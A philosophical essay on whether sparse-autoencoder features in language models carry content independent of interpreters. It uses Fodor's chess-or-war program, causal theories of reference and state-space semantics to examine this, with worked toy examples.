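# Whether neural network features can have conceptual content without an interpreter

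## What it would take for a feature to mean something

A neural network computes by turning lists of numbers into other lists of numbers. In a language model, each layer produces a new list for every piece of the input text, and the last layer gives probabilities for the next piece. Training determines the lists in between, and nobody decides beforehand what they should stand for. Interpretability researchers try to work out from these numbers how the network arrives at its output. Much of this work involves picking out patterns and giving them names, such as "Golden Gate Bridge" or "deception". Such a name might describe something the network has, or only how an outside observer makes sense of the network.

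*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes a pattern in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet that became active when the model processed a short Python function in which the variable "right" was misspelled "rihgt". The pattern also became active on the same typo in C and Scheme code, but not in walking directions written in English. It responded to other errors too, such as code that divides by zero or asserts that 1 equals 2. When the researchers forced the pattern to three times its maximum while the model processed a correct function for adding 1 and 2, the model produced an error message. When they forced it strongly negative on the misspelled function, the model gave 3, the result the code would have returned without the typo. They concluded that the pattern represents a broad variety of errors in code.

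On one reading of that conclusion, the network has a state that is about errors in code, and forcing that state on makes the network wrong about the function it is reading, much as a person can be wrong. On the other reading, "error in code" is a summary that people wrote after looking at many examples. A number increased and the network produced an error message, but nothing inside it was mistaken. Every observation in the previous paragraph fits both readings, so more observations of the same kind may not decide between them.

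### How researchers find a feature

An *activation* is the list of numbers at one place in the network for one piece of text. A list of D numbers is a point in a space of D dimensions, and a direction in that space is a fixed proportion among the numbers. Early work looked at single neurons, which amounts to looking at one number in the list at a time. But as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, recount in their survey of the field, single neurons often respond to several things that seem to have nothing to do with each other. So researchers turned to directions, and the standard tool for finding them is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

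$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + f_1\mathbf{d}_1 + f_2\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + f_F\mathbf{d}_F$$

Here **x** is the activation, **b** is a fixed offset (the bias), each **d** is a direction in the dictionary, and each *f* is the strength of that direction on the current input. An encoder computes the strengths from **x**, setting any negative result to zero, and a decoder adds up the directions, scaled by their strengths. Training minimizes the squared difference between the activation and its reconstruction, plus a penalty that grows with the total of the strengths and drives most of them to zero. Each direction is a candidate feature.

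Suppose an activation has only two numbers, the bias is (0.5, 0.5), and the dictionary holds the three directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If the activation is (2.3, 2.9), strengths of 0, 0 and 3 reproduce it exactly, since 3 times (0.6, 0.8) is (1.8, 2.4) and the bias supplies the rest. So do strengths of 1.8, 2.4 and 0. The activation itself doesn't settle which set to use, but the penalty pushes training towards the first, whose strengths add up to 3 rather than 4.2. The single slanted direction is therefore the active one, and a researcher who looks up the texts on which it is active will give it a name. If the dictionary had lacked that direction, the same activation would have yielded two features and presumably two other names.

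Real dictionaries are much bigger. The largest that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million directions, fewer than 300 of which were active on an average piece of text. The reconstructions from each of their three SAEs accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations, so the features left up to 35 percent unexplained.

Barez and colleagues treat it as an open problem whether an autoencoder finds the features the original network computes with, since it may produce features that the network does not contain. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that there must be one correct way to divide a network into parts. When a larger dictionary splits one feature into several finer ones, they suggest, each version may serve some explanatory purpose, just as biologists describe both organs and cells. Different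 divisions can all be accurate, so the choice of units need not make a feature's content depend entirely on the interpreter. But if a researcher's settings help determine which units there are, finding a unit in a dictionary is weak evidence that the network has the concept named in the unit's label.

The labels are also indirect. People cannot label millions of features, so a language model writes a description of each one from sample texts and then uses that description to predict where else the feature will be active. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, says that just under half of units seem interpretable, and adds that this figure is hard to assess because Claude itself did the interpreting.

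### Vehicle, content, denotation, concept

Researchers use the word "feature" for different things, which has caused a fair amount of confusion. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several uses, including single neurons, linear directions, and the nodes of circuits (small subnetworks that produce a given behaviour). These are all parts of the network that one can intervene on. Williams (2024), in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, points to a worse ambiguity, between parts of the network and properties of the input. In an influential 2020 paper on image classifiers, Olah and colleagues wrote that features "are connected by weights", which makes them parts of the network, but also wrote of neurons that recognise "dog related features", which are properties of the dog. Elhage and colleagues (2022) mostly used the word for properties of the input,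 but occasionally for the neurons that detect them.

Philosophers distinguish between the *vehicle* of a representation, which is the state inside the system that does the representing, and its *content*, which is what the state is about and so what can make it correct or mistaken. For the code error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, the vehicle is a direction in the activations of a middle layer, and the content, if it has one, is that there is an error in the code. Only the vehicle affects later layers, which would respond in the same way to the same numbers whatever those numbers were about. It is clearest to use "feature" only for the vehicle, because using the word for the content too would assume that the vehicle has content.

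Current definitions do not quite remove the need for an interpreter. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across contexts, and they allow that a network may have concepts for which people lack words. They define a feature as a geometric structure whose activity predicts a concept's presence and has a causal bearing on it. But they also use "feature" for any representation that corresponds to a *human-interpretable* concept, which makes the term depend on a human reader even though their definition of a concept does not.

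Content also differs from *denotation*, the thing or property in the world that a state stands for. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, counts an imagined unicorn among the things one can represent, though there is no unicorn to denote. A state can also denote something without having content about it. The number on a cloakroom ticket stands for a particular coat, but nothing on the ticket is about coats, or about standing for things. If the attendant keeps a book that matches numbers to coats, the cloakroom has a *represented denotation*, a further record of what the number stands for. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made this point against computer programs whose symbols could just as well be about chess as about a war.

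Having a *concept* requires still more. The height of the mercury in a thermometer represents the temperature in a loose sense, but nobody credits the thermometer with the concept of heat. Somebody who has the concept of an error can think that this line contains one, that the next line does not, or that the programmer put it there on purpose, and can draw conclusions from each thought. The concept of an error is part of each of these thoughts, combined with other concepts. The code-error feature recurs across Python, C and Scheme, which is some evidence of reuse but little evidence of combination. Williams and colleagues consider it an open question whether and how models build representations of whole facts out of representations of objects and properties. Chalmers accordingly recommends "feature" as the neutral word, though he allows that many features may well correspond to concepts.

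### The reader's reader

A red flag on a beach means danger only because swimmers take it that way. If features are like flags, the code-error direction is about errors only because someone or something reads it that way.

If a state has content only when something reads it, and the reader is a researcher, then the direction had no meaning whenever nobody was studying it. Her reading is also a state with content, since it is about the direction and about errors, so it needs a reader too, and so does that reader's state. The same problem arises if the reader is inside the network. If later layers read the direction, and their reading consists of states that are about errors, those states need readers further on, and the network eventually runs out of layers. Philosophers of mind call this the homunculus problem, after the little man who would have to sit in the head and look at the pictures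 there.

So either some states have content without an interpreter, or all content depends on an interpreter, including the content of the interpreter's own thoughts. In the first case, we need to know what gives those states their content and whether a direction in a language model could get content in the same way. In the second, labeling a feature is no more suspect than ascribing a belief to another person, and "that is only our interpretation" is not much of an objection.

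The answer depends on how much "reading" requires. In a thin sense, a lock reads a key, because it responds to the key's shape without needing any state about keys. Jacqueline Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, divides a network in a way that fits this sense, with the layers below some point encoding the input as an activation and the layers above decoding the activation into an output. Baker and colleagues make a related point about format. Whether information is usable always depends on who or what has to use it, so one could say that an encrypted file represents its original contents only for those who hold the decryption key. On this view there is always a reader, but it does not have to understand anything, so no regress of interpreters begins. However, responding causally to something does not require having thoughts about it, and it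 remains to be shown what the later layers of a network do that a lock does not.

### Three tests

To check a label, researchers can start from three tests that Harding proposed for language models, adapting conditions that many philosophers of cognitive science accept. An activation represents a property of the input if it carries information about that property, if the system uses this information to perform its task, and if the activation could in principle misrepresent the property. In one of her toy examples, the language model BERT has to sort sentences into grammatical and ungrammatical. It rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suggests that it mistook "waltzes" for a verb. This suggestion makes sense only if some state in BERT carries information about parts of speech, BERT uses that state in its task, and the state is wrong in this case.

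The test for information is the easiest to run and the easiest to pass. Researchers train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts the property from the activation, and measure how accurately it does so. Smoke carries information about fire, as *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes, and thermometers carry information about temperature. Baker and colleagues add that information alone gives no definite content. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one simultaneously carries information about an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects, and a bit of texture. The evidence that the code-error feature carries information about errors consists of examples that the team looked through. They do not claim that the feature covers every sort of error, and they suspect that other features respond to other sorts.

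Testing whether a system uses information about a property requires an intervention. Harding removes that information from the activation, leaves the rest unchanged, and checks whether the system gets worse at its task. The steering experiments on the code-error feature also intervene, and they show that the direction can change the model's output in ways that fit the label. But they set the feature either to three times its maximum, which is more than it reached in the data used to find that maximum, or to a negative strength, which the autoencoder never assigns to any input. This leaves some doubt about whether the feature has the same effect at its ordinary strength in an ordinary run.

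Misrepresentation is the most interesting and most disputed of the three. For Harding, a representation is incorrect if it leads later layers to process the input as though it had a property it lacks. On the philosopher Fred Dretske's account, a state carries the information that there is a fire only if there is a fire, so carrying information cannot by itself explain misrepresentation. Baker and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with people who see faces in electrical outlets. Suppose the brain's face area responds to an outlet just as it does to a face. If we go by correlation alone, the area represents "a face or something that looks like one", and it is right every time. Its response to the outlet is a mistake only if we add that its job is to find other people. Similarly, if the code-error feature responds to a correct but odd-looking function, either it has misrepresented the function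 as faulty or its content was "faulty or odd-looking code" all along, and we can't tell which from any list of the inputs that activate it.

Harding calls these tests building blocks for a theory of representation and does not claim they are necessary and sufficient. She also applies them only to parts of a system that represent properties of its input, so a feature could pass all three while the network still lacked the concept. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the requirement of misrepresentation, on the ground that representation and misrepresentation alone explain neither success nor failure. It also objects to tying the criteria to particular tasks, because that makes claims about what a model represents less general. The case of the outlets suggests that anyone who drops the misrepresentation requirement will need another way to determine which of several correlated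 things a state is about.

Theories differ on what pins down a state's content, and Shea, who works on representation in the cognitive sciences, sees no strong consensus yet. If coherence is enough, the direction in Claude 3 Sonnet is about errors in code because that one reading makes sense of all the occasions on which it is active and of its relations to other states. On a causal-role theory, content depends on what causes the state and what the state causes. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) work with a view of this kind in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. Other theories require a causal link to the world, in this case a chain from actual faulty programs to the state, which for a language model has to pass through text that people wrote. Shea ties content to function, so that a state's relations to the world and its part in internal processing count towards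 content when they serve some task, which a system can acquire through learning. Interpretationists take the other way out of the regress and hold that a state has whatever content the best overall reading of the system assigns to it.

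## A program that could be about chess or about war

If a coherent pattern of use were enough to give a state its content, two machines with the same pattern would have states with the same content. Following a suggestion by the philosopher Georges Rey, Fodor described a case where that seems wrong in "Tom Swift and His Procedural Grandmother" (1978). One computer program simulates the Six-Day War of 1967, and another simulates a game of chess. Programmers write such programs using names like "tank" or "bishop", but a compiler translates the text into machine instructions in which those names play no part. The two programs could happen to compile to the same instructions. A machine running one program would then go through a history "identical, step by step" to that of a machine running the other (Fodor, quoted in Rapaport 2015, *On the Relation of Computing to the World*).

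According to Dennett's *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science* (1991), Fodor's target was artificial intelligence in general and procedural semantics in particular. Procedural semantics is, roughly, the view that the meaning of a word or sentence consists of procedures for using it. For example, somebody who understands "Is there a red block on the table?" has a routine for finding out. The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird had written about procedural semantics in *Cognition* in 1977, and Rapaport's *Some References on the Procedural-Declarative Controversy* (2001) lists three further papers in the exchange between him and Fodor, the last from 1979. If meaning consisted only of procedures, the symbols in both of Fodor's machines would have to be about the same things, and somebody playing chess on one of them might be moving tanks around without knowing it.

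It would take an extraordinary coincidence for a full war simulation and a chess program to match in this way, but Fodor only needs it to be possible. Rapaport collects some milder cases. One method for analysing X-ray diffraction data also solves Sudoku puzzles after a few modifications. Rapaport also retells a story about the mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, who overheard some chemists puzzling over a molecular structure and thought they were discussing lattice theory, a branch of mathematics, because everything they said made sense as lattice theory. De Bruijn gave them the solution in terms of lattices, which they understood as chemistry. Rapaport leaves open whether they were all talking about the same thing, though it would be hard to persuade the chemists that they had never been talking about their molecule.

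### Four symbols and two rules

A program small enough to check by hand has the same double life. It has four symbols, A, B, C and D, and writes lines on a tape by two rules:

1. After the line ACB, write BD.
2. After the line BD, write ACB.

When started with ACB, the program writes BD, ACB, BD and so on until somebody switches it off. Here are two ways to read the symbols.

| Symbol | Chess reading | War reading |
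|---|---|---|
| A | the white queen | an artillery battery |
| B | the black king | a supply convoy |
| C | gives check to | shells |
| D | moves to another square | moves to another road |

In the chess reading, the queen gives check, the king moves, and the queen gives check again, a pattern chess players call perpetual check. In the war reading, the battery shells the convoy, the convoy changes roads, and the battery shells it again. Every line and every step between lines makes sense in both readings, and each symbol keeps the same meaning throughout a given reading.

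The philosopher Robert Cummins illustrated the general situation in *Interpretational Semantics* with a picture named after London's Tower Bridge. The lower span is what a device physically does. An adding machine, for instance, turns a series of button presses into a display. The upper span is the function people say it computes, in this case addition. The uprights are the interpretation, which matches button presses and displays with numbers. The machine adds because, under that interpretation, the display always represents the sum of the numbers entered. In the four-symbol program, the two rules are the lower span, and at least two upper spans fit it.

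Coherence does exclude some readings. If A were the black king and B the white queen, the first line would have a king giving check to a queen, which is impossible in chess. A longer computation can exclude more, as in an example Rapaport takes from the philosopher Michael Rescorla. A program finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by dividing one by the other, keeping the remainder, and repeating. Given the numerals 115 and 20, it outputs 5, which is correct in ordinary base-10 notation. In base 13 the same numerals stand for 187 and 26, whose greatest common divisor is 1. The base-13 reading fails at the first step, where the program's remainder is 15. That numeral means 18 in base 13, but dividing 187 by 26 leaves a remainder of 5.

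So one might hope that a big enough program would leave only one reading standing. Unfortunately there is a general reason why it would not. Suppose that on some reading each name stands for a thing and a relation symbol stands for the relation *R*. Take any one-to-one matching *h* between those things and some other things, let each name stand for the thing that *h* matches with its old denotation, and let the relation symbol stand for

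$$R' = \{(h(x), h(y)) : (x, y) \in R\}$$

Then *h*(*x*) bears *R′* to *h*(*y*) exactly when *x* bears *R* to *y*. Every line that was true on the old reading is true on the new one, and every step that preserved truth still does. Adding more rules doesn't single out one reading, because the same construction works for the larger program.

However, *R′* may be a relation that nobody would have thought of. A defender of coherence can refuse such readings and accept only those that use natural relations. Fodor's example is harder to rule out this way, because wars and chess games are both ordinary things for a program to be about.

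*Does a computer think if no one is around to see it?* describes a much more ambiguous program. If we grant that the computer running it is thinking of some number, we have to conclude that it is thinking in parallel of every number within a range. The user interface shows only one of these numbers, and extracting the others takes so much computation that one could object that the computation produces them rather than finds them. That objection doesn't apply to the four-symbol program, where each reading is a table with four rows. The paper also argues that human minds lack this ambiguity and therefore cannot be reduced to computation. Fodor, by contrast, thought that the mind computes, so he needed another explanation of why his thoughts were about one thing and not another.

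### The formality condition

He set out his account of the computing mind in "Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology" (1980), which Haugeland reprinted in *Mind Design*. Its central claim, the *formality condition*, is that mental processes have access only to the formal properties of mental representations. Formal properties are those that are not semantic, so the order of the letters on a tape is formal, but truth, reference and meaning are not. The four-symbol program satisfies the condition because its rules mention only letters.

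Fodor admits that he can't define formality exactly, because he has no complete list of the semantic properties it excludes. He says instead that formal operations apply to things by something like their shape. He counts rotating a mental image as a formal operation, even though an image has no obvious syntax. This makes it reasonable to extend the formality condition to neural networks, which his paper doesn't discuss, because their layers also respond only to a representation's vehicle and not to its content.

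The senses don't get around the restriction in Fodor's account, because he pictures them as devices that write symbols on the machine's tape. What the machine does next depends on those symbols, and it would do the same if a demon typed them to deceive it.

Fodor's main reason for accepting the condition is that people act on things as they represent them. Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta, who was his mother, so in one sense he wanted to marry his mother. But only his wanting to marry Jocasta explains why he courted her. Fodor concludes that if two thoughts lead to different behaviour, they must differ in form, since it is hard to see how else they could have different effects. He also sketches an argument that nothing else is possible. The instruction "take an umbrella if it is raining" differs from "take an umbrella if you believe it is raining", because you can be wrong about the weather.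 Yet the only way to try to follow the first is to find out as well as you can whether it is raining, and then act on what you believe. Adding "whether or not you believe it is" to the first instruction would not help anyone follow it.

Fodor's example of a working system is SHRDLU, a block-moving program that the computer scientist Terry Winograd wrote around 1970. In *Procedural Model of Language Understanding*, Winograd (1973) argued that one cannot separate a person's use of language from the rest of what the person knows, but that it would be folly to try to give a program all of that knowledge. So his program dealt with a tiny world of geometric blocks. It could arrange them on request, report what it saw and remembered, make simple plans, and discuss all this more or less in English.

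Winograd's machine had no real blocks to move, so he arranged its memory to hold the data it would have held if there had been some. Fodor writes that all its beliefs were therefore false, and that this made no difference to the machine, which was "a mere computer which dreams that it's a robot". Using real blocks doesn't necessarily make the program sensitive to what happens to them. Rapaport once watched a demonstration in which a robot failed to pick up a misplaced block, and the program went on executing perfectly.

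### The case for an outside reader

Fodor's next example is a machine that answers baseball questions. When someone asks which National League pitcher had the most wins since Dizzy Dean, it prints that Robin Roberts won 28. The programmer can interpret the printout as a statement about Roberts, but Fodor says the machine "has no access to that interpretation" and its computations would be the same without it. In his view, the machine has not referred to Roberts.

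This doesn't fit well with what Fodor says about the blocks program. A belief must have content to be false, so if all of SHRDLU's beliefs are false, they must have content. But if the baseball machine's printout isn't about Roberts, it's unclear why SHRDLU's states would be about blocks. Perhaps Fodor means only that the beliefs are false on the reading Winograd intended. Many of them would be true if SHRDLU's symbols instead denoted the records in its own memory, which the program does consult and change. Fodor doesn't consider this reading, although it is available for any system whose whole environment consists of data.

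A sceptic about feature labels could use the baseball argument almost unchanged. Nothing in the machine represents what its symbols denote, and it would take the same steps however they were read. So the machine produces a pattern, and whoever reads the printout supplies the denotation. Searle (2002) raises a similar worry about semantics if programs are purely syntactical. Neither Fodor nor Searle was discussing features in language models, but if the argument works for the baseball machine, it looks even stronger for the code-error direction in Claude 3 Sonnet. Nobody meant that direction to be about anything, and its label came later, whereas the baseball machine at least had a programmer who meant its output to be about baseball.

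However, the argument concludes that a reader fixes the denotation because nothing the machine has access to does, without ruling out other possibilities.

### Fodor's reply

On Fodor's view, brains satisfy the formality condition too, so the sceptic's argument would apply to his own thoughts about Robin Roberts, and it threatens to make every thought depend on an outside reader. Fodor answers that representations can have semantic properties even if the processes that operate on them have no access to those properties. When he thinks that Roberts won 28, he is thinking about Roberts. If no formal operation makes this so, something else must, and he suggests it is how he and Roberts are causally situated in the world. He does not insist that a causal chain runs from one to the other, and nothing in his head has to describe the causal facts, whatever they turn out to be.

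The four-symbol program can illustrate this, though the example is not Fodor's. An engineer removes the second rule from two copies of the program and has an external device supply the line ACB instead. In the first copy, a camera above a chessboard writes ACB whenever the white queen gives check to the black king, and a mechanical arm moves the king when the program answers BD. In the second, a sensor writes ACB whenever a certain artillery battery shells a certain convoy, and a radio sends BD to the drivers as an order to change roads. Both machines use the same rule and symbols, and neither tape has a symbol for the camera, the sensor or the wiring. On the causal account, A denotes the queen in the first machine and the battery in the second. If the engineer swapped the machines and left them in place long enough, A would presumably come to denote something else in each, though the program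 would run as before.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam had already described a human version, which Fodor discusses at length. Exact physical duplicates of the people of Greater Boston live on a distant planet, where the stuff they call "water" is a compound called XYZ instead of H₂O. Putnam holds that the Bostonians think about H₂O and their duplicates do not, even though the same things go on in their heads. Fodor notes that one could disagree and say that XYZ is another kind of water.

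He draws a mostly pessimistic conclusion from the example. He is sure that some relation connects his thoughts with Roberts, but doubts that there will ever be a science of such relations. A law that connected thoughts with salt would have to describe salt in scientific terms, as NaCl and not as "what Granny likes with her herring". So a psychologist who wanted such laws for everything people think about would have to wait until the other sciences were complete.

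The 1980 reply is a somewhat thin answer to the sceptic because it says that a relation fixes denotation without saying which relation. Fodor later tried to combine computation with the view that content consists only of causal or lawlike relations between representations and the world, as Brook and Stainton (1997) describe in *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*. Critics questioned the details. *Has content been naturalized?* (1991) asks what makes a mental representation express a particular property in the environment, such as being a shoe. Putnam, in *A Theory of Reference*, treats the same difficulty as a version of a problem he traces back to Kant, and disagrees with much of Fodor's philosophy. A causal theory also has to explain why a state denotes one of its causes and not all of them together, which philosophers call the disjunction problem.

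These are serious gaps in a theory of content. But the sceptic claimed that only a reader could fix denotation, and that claim fails if a causal relation could fix it too.

### Denotation without a record of it

Tyler Burge's *Other Bodies* gives a simpler case than Putnam's. Alfred believes of a certain apple that it is wholesome, and he is right. If an identical-looking apple, rotten inside, had been there instead, Alfred's experiences, dispositions to behave and inner causal states would have been the same. But his belief would have been about the other apple, and false. Philosophers call such attitudes *de re*, Latin for "about the thing". Kent Bach's *"De re" belief and methodological solipsism* (1982) discusses how they fit with Fodor's restriction.

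On a natural account of the apple case, Alfred's belief is about whichever apple he stands in the right relation to, presumably the one he is looking at. He doesn't have to represent that relation. A child can think about the apple in front of her before she has any idea what seeing is or what makes a thought about one thing and not another. On this account, denotation holds because of where the thinker is and what she is in contact with, and it requires no further thought.

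Even if the system represented what its symbols denote, that would not settle what they denote. Suppose a programmer adds a glossary to the original four-symbol program. She introduces a new symbol, F, meant as another name for the white queen, and a line that defines A as denoting F. But F also needs to be interpreted. It denotes the queen on the chess reading and the battery on the war reading, and the glossary is true on both. Storing the English words "white queen" in the machine would only add more marks that could be about something else. So a symbol can't get its denotation from the system's representation of it, because that representation would need a reader too, and the regress would start again.

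A record of what a symbol stands for is still useful for other purposes, such as noticing mistakes. The cloakroom attendant who keeps a book can discover that she has handed over the wrong coat. Rapaport recalls that when he first used a spreadsheet, a teaching assistant told him which cells to click on, and he did so with no idea that the clicks were meant to add two numbers. He leaves open whether he was adding. If he was, he did it without representing it, and he couldn't have noticed that he had clicked on the wrong cell until she told him what the clicks were for.

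So the sceptic may be right that a system needs further states about what its symbols stand for before it can do more than denote, such as check its symbols, correct them, or have the *concept* of a chess queen and not just a sign for one. Neither Fodor's reply nor Burge's apple is evidence against this, since they show only that a sign can stand for something without any of it.

### What coherence cannot supply

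Fodor's reply gets rid of the inner reader, but accepting it means giving up the idea that coherence alone fixes denotation. The engineer's two machines have the same rule, symbols and relations between symbols, yet on the causal account A denotes something different in each. Similarly, in interpretability, showing that "deception" makes sense of how a feature relates to other features is not enough to show that the feature is about deception, because another reading might make equal sense of those relations.

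One way to resist is to deny that meaning requires denotation. *The "Fodor"-FODOR fallacy bites back*, written in reply to Fodor and the philosopher Ernest Lepore, defends inferential role semantics, the view that a symbol's meaning is its role in inference. It argues that the view is perfectly reasonable and has had some technological successes. A supporter could say that A means the same in both machines, roughly "something that does C to B, after which B does D". This position is consistent, but it gives A much thinner content than "the white queen" or "an artillery battery", so both labels would still overstate what the machine has.

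Intervening on the program doesn't show which reading is correct either. If someone stops the original program after it has written BD, wipes the tape and writes ACB by hand, the program writes BD again. Somebody who favours the chess reading expected the king to move when the queen gave check, and somebody who favours the war reading expected the convoy to change roads when the battery fired, so both count the experiment as a success. The formality condition predicts this. If processes respond only to the form of a state, changing the state can show what the form does, but the result will fit every reading that fitted the pattern before. Fodor draws a strong conclusion from the same idea, that truth and reference "aren't psychological categories".

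Steering a feature in a language model is an intervention of this kind. If the steered model produced only letters like A and D, its behaviour would not settle what the feature denotes either. But a language model reads and produces words that people already use to talk about bridges, bugs and lies, and researchers label a feature partly by checking which texts activate it. This is evidence about what causes the feature as well as how it coheres with others, so the labels are better supported than the two readings of the four-symbol program. Fodor's reply gives a reason to care about this difference, though he and his critics were not writing about language models.

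How much a causal theory helps depends on the label. The code-error feature responds to errors such as misspelled variable names, which are in the text the model receives. For a bridge feature, the model receives only words or pictures that people have produced, much as SHRDLU had only records in its memory. The theory then has to explain why the feature denotes the bridge rather than those words and pictures.

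## Networks compared by the geometry of their states

The four-symbol program is so simple that it was easy to find two readings that fit it. The states of a neural network have richer relations because they can be similar to different degrees. A network that sorts colours may have similar states for two shades of green and a very different one for purple. The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that a state's content is its position among the network's other states.

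Each possible state of a layer is a point in a space with one axis for each unit. One of Churchland's examples is a small network that learned to recognise faces from 64 photographs of eleven people and 13 photographs of other things. Townsend (2023) recounts in *Representation in Neural Networks* that, after training, faces produced states in one region of the middle layer's space and other scenes produced states in another. The face region had a male part and a female part, and each person had a smaller area within one of them. A point halfway between the average male and the average female state corresponded to a face of ambiguous gender.

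In his early work Churchland also gave each axis a meaning. One of his diagrams shows a space of faces whose axes are properties such as the width of the nose, so a face's position depends on how much of each property it has. In their 1992 book *Holism*, Fodor and Lepore called this view state-space semantics and objected that it assumed what it was meant to explain. They argued that two people's concepts can have the same position only if the people share a space, and that they share a space only if their axes mean the same thing. They concluded that "this is surely just the old semantic identity problem back again".

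Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, also ask where the axes get their meaning. If a concept gets its content from its position on an axis, the axis can't get its content from the concepts that lie on it. They take Churchland to answer that causal relations to the world fix what the axes mean. But if a causal relation to red things is enough to give the redness axis its meaning, a causal relation to dogs should be enough to give the concept of a dog its content, and the concept's position in the space isn't needed.

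By 1998 Churchland had stopped relying on the axes and held that only the relative positions of states matter. On this view, lines drawn between the average states for each category form a solid, and two networks represent things alike if their solids have the same shape, regardless of orientation. He thought there would generally be only one way to match two such solids.

### Colours without named axes

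Churchland's evidence came from Laakso and Cottrell's *How Can I Know What You Think?* (1998), a fuller version of which they published in 2000. They trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each sample had been measured for how strongly it reflected light of different wavelengths. They encoded the samples in four ways, which they compared to the sense organs of different species. The "real" encoding gave the network twelve readings as numbers between 0 and 1. The "binary" encoding turned the same readings into 96 zeros and ones, and the "gaussian" encoding spread each reading over five units. The "sequential" encoding omitted the readings and gave the network only the sample's number in the list.

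For each network, they recorded the state of the middle layer on every sample and computed the distance between every pair of states, which for 627 samples makes 196,251 distances. If **x**ᵢ is the first network's state on sample *i* and **y**ᵢ is the second network's state on the same sample, their measure of similarity is the correlation

$$r = \mathrm{corr}\big(\lVert \mathbf{x}_i-\mathbf{x}_j\rVert,\ \lVert \mathbf{y}_i-\mathbf{y}_j\rVert\big)$$

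taken over all pairs *i*, *j*. It is 1 when the two sets of distances rise and fall exactly together and around 0 when they are unrelated. Rotating, reflecting, shifting or uniformly enlarging either space makes no difference, and the two layers need not have the same number of units.

In a first experiment every network had three units in its middle layer. In a second, Laakso and Cottrell varied the number from one to ten and used only the real and sequential encodings. Networks with one or two units failed to learn the task. The others gave these results:

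| States compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Same encoding, different starting weights (first experiment) | above 0.87 |
| Real, binary and gaussian encodings with each other (first experiment) | above 0.8 |
| Real encoding, 3 to 10 units (second experiment) | 0.934 on average |
| Sequential encoding, 3 to 10 units (second experiment) | 0.934 on average |
| Real with sequential encoding (second experiment) | about 0.3 |
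| Middle layer with its own input (second experiment) | 0.23 real, 0.33 sequential |

The low figures in the last row mean that the middle layers were not just copying the arrangement of their inputs. Townsend repeated all the experiments and got similar results. So researchers can measure whether two networks have the same structure without knowing what any axis means, which Fodor and Lepore had said Churchland could not do.

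The evidence about different "species" is less impressive because the distances between samples in the real and gaussian encodings were almost perfectly correlated before training, and those in the binary encoding correlated with both at about 0.6. The sequential encoding was different, and agreement with it fell to about 0.3 in the second experiment. Laakso and Cottrell attribute this drop mostly to shorter training.

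Fodor and Lepore replied that the measure does not address their question. They had asked about axes that stand for properties, such as hardness or animacy. In these experiments, each axis stands for a unit, and a position on it is that unit's level of activity. Matching states across networks of different sizes shows that the states are alike as patterns of activity, but showing that they are alike in content takes a further argument. Fodor and Lepore compare the matching problem to the question of how jets and diesels can both be engines, which has nothing in particular to do with meaning.

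Laakso and Cottrell also argue that if content is position among other states, then states with the same distance relations have the same content, whatever the axes are. But this assumes Churchland's proposal, and their own sequential networks are a reason to doubt it. Those networks never received any information about light. The first 115 samples in the list were red and the next 120 yellow, so a network could do the task by learning where in the list each colour ends. The distances between states matched as closely across the sequential networks as they did across the networks that received light readings. We therefore can't tell from the sequential networks' shared structure whether their states were about colours or about places in a list.

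### Six hues on a circle

An even simpler case shows that two networks can match perfectly even if they represent every hue with a different state. Suppose red, yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta lie at equal intervals around a circle of radius 1. Neighbouring hues are 1 apart, hues two places apart are √3 (about 1.73) apart, and opposite hues are 2 apart. Moving every hue one place round, so that red takes yellow's place, yellow takes green's, and so on, leaves the distance between every pair of hues unchanged. If one network's states for the six hues have the first arrangement and another's have the second, the two networks' distances have a correlation of exactly 1.

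There are 720 ways to assign six hues to six places. Twelve of them, the six rotations and their mirror images, preserve all the distances. The geometry therefore rules out the other 708 but gives no reason to prefer any one of the twelve.

Colours as people see them are less regular. The purest yellow is much lighter than the purest blue. Suppose we reflect this by moving yellow out to 1.5 from the centre. Any assignment that keeps all the distances must now leave yellow in place, so the only ones left are the original and its mirror image, in which red swaps with green and magenta with cyan. If red also moves out to 1.2, only the original is left. Churchland's expectation that shapes usually match in only one way is reasonable for irregular shapes like this one.

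However, two real networks never match exactly, so it matters how much worse the wrong matches fit. With yellow at 1.5 and the other five hues at 1, moving every hue one place round lowers the correlation to 0.78. With yellow at 1.1, the same move lowers it only to 0.99, which is higher than the average of 0.934 that Laakso and Cottrell found between networks whose representations they called essentially identical. So asymmetries help identify the right match only if they are large compared with the ordinary differences between networks.

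They also help only to choose among colours. Six villages around a lake could be as far from each other on a map as the six hues are, with one village further out where yellow is. The villages would fit the network's states exactly as well as the hues do, and for any further irregularity in the hues we can imagine villages that share it. The chess and war program had the same problem, and requiring natural relations doesn't solve it, since distance on a map is about as natural as relations get. Asymmetry can rule out every rearrangement of a given set of things, but it can't show which set the states are about.

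Laakso and Cottrell could ignore this because they knew which sample had produced each state and compared the states that the same sample produced in two networks. But the distances between states don't include this information about each state's cause.

### Meaning without reference

Perhaps a state can mean something without being about one set of things rather than another. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) defend a version of this view in *Meaning without reference in large language models*. They hold that meaning comes from conceptual role, the way a concept relates to other concepts, and that reference is an optional part of that role. Language models probably have some of the right relations, so on this view they probably have some meaning.

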